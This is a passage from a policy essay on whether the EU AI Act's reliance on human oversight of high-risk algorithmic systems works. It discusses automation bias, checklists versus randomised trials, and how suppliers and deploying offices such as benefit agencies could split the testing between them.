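An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the Act wrongly assumed human oversight would work. The author reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article proposed that the Act require randomised trials of oversight as part of the checks on high-risk systems. It said nobody should use a system in its current form if oversight couldn't prevent its biases. Green similarly wants agencies to produce evidence before they rely on human review.

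The main alternative is a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum's sample items include whether the overseer has received training, knows about the tendency to trust the system too much, and has a stop button. They expect checklists to be cheap but possibly ineffective, and experiments to be informative but to require a lot of money and expertise. One compromise they mention is to run experiments only where the checklist gives an unclear result, but that wouldn't help with Office B, which could tick all three items and so get a clear result.

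It is also unclear who should run the tests. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act makes suppliers responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls some causes of that bias, such as motivation and working conditions. A supplier's trial with rested volunteers therefore can't show that review works in a particular benefit office, and the office may be unable to change a screen that performs badly.

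The law could divide the work accordingly. Suppliers would run the large randomised trials of the software and its explanations, since they can spread the cost over many customers. Each office would run the smaller test with planted errors on its own staff and publish the result. The smaller test takes 77 hours of reviewing plus the time to prepare the files, which most offices could manage, and small municipalities could share a set of cases. EDPS has called for standard measures of how well oversight performs, and in 2025 European and international bodies were drafting standards on human oversight. If those standards required both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, Office B could no longer pass by citing its 400 overrides.
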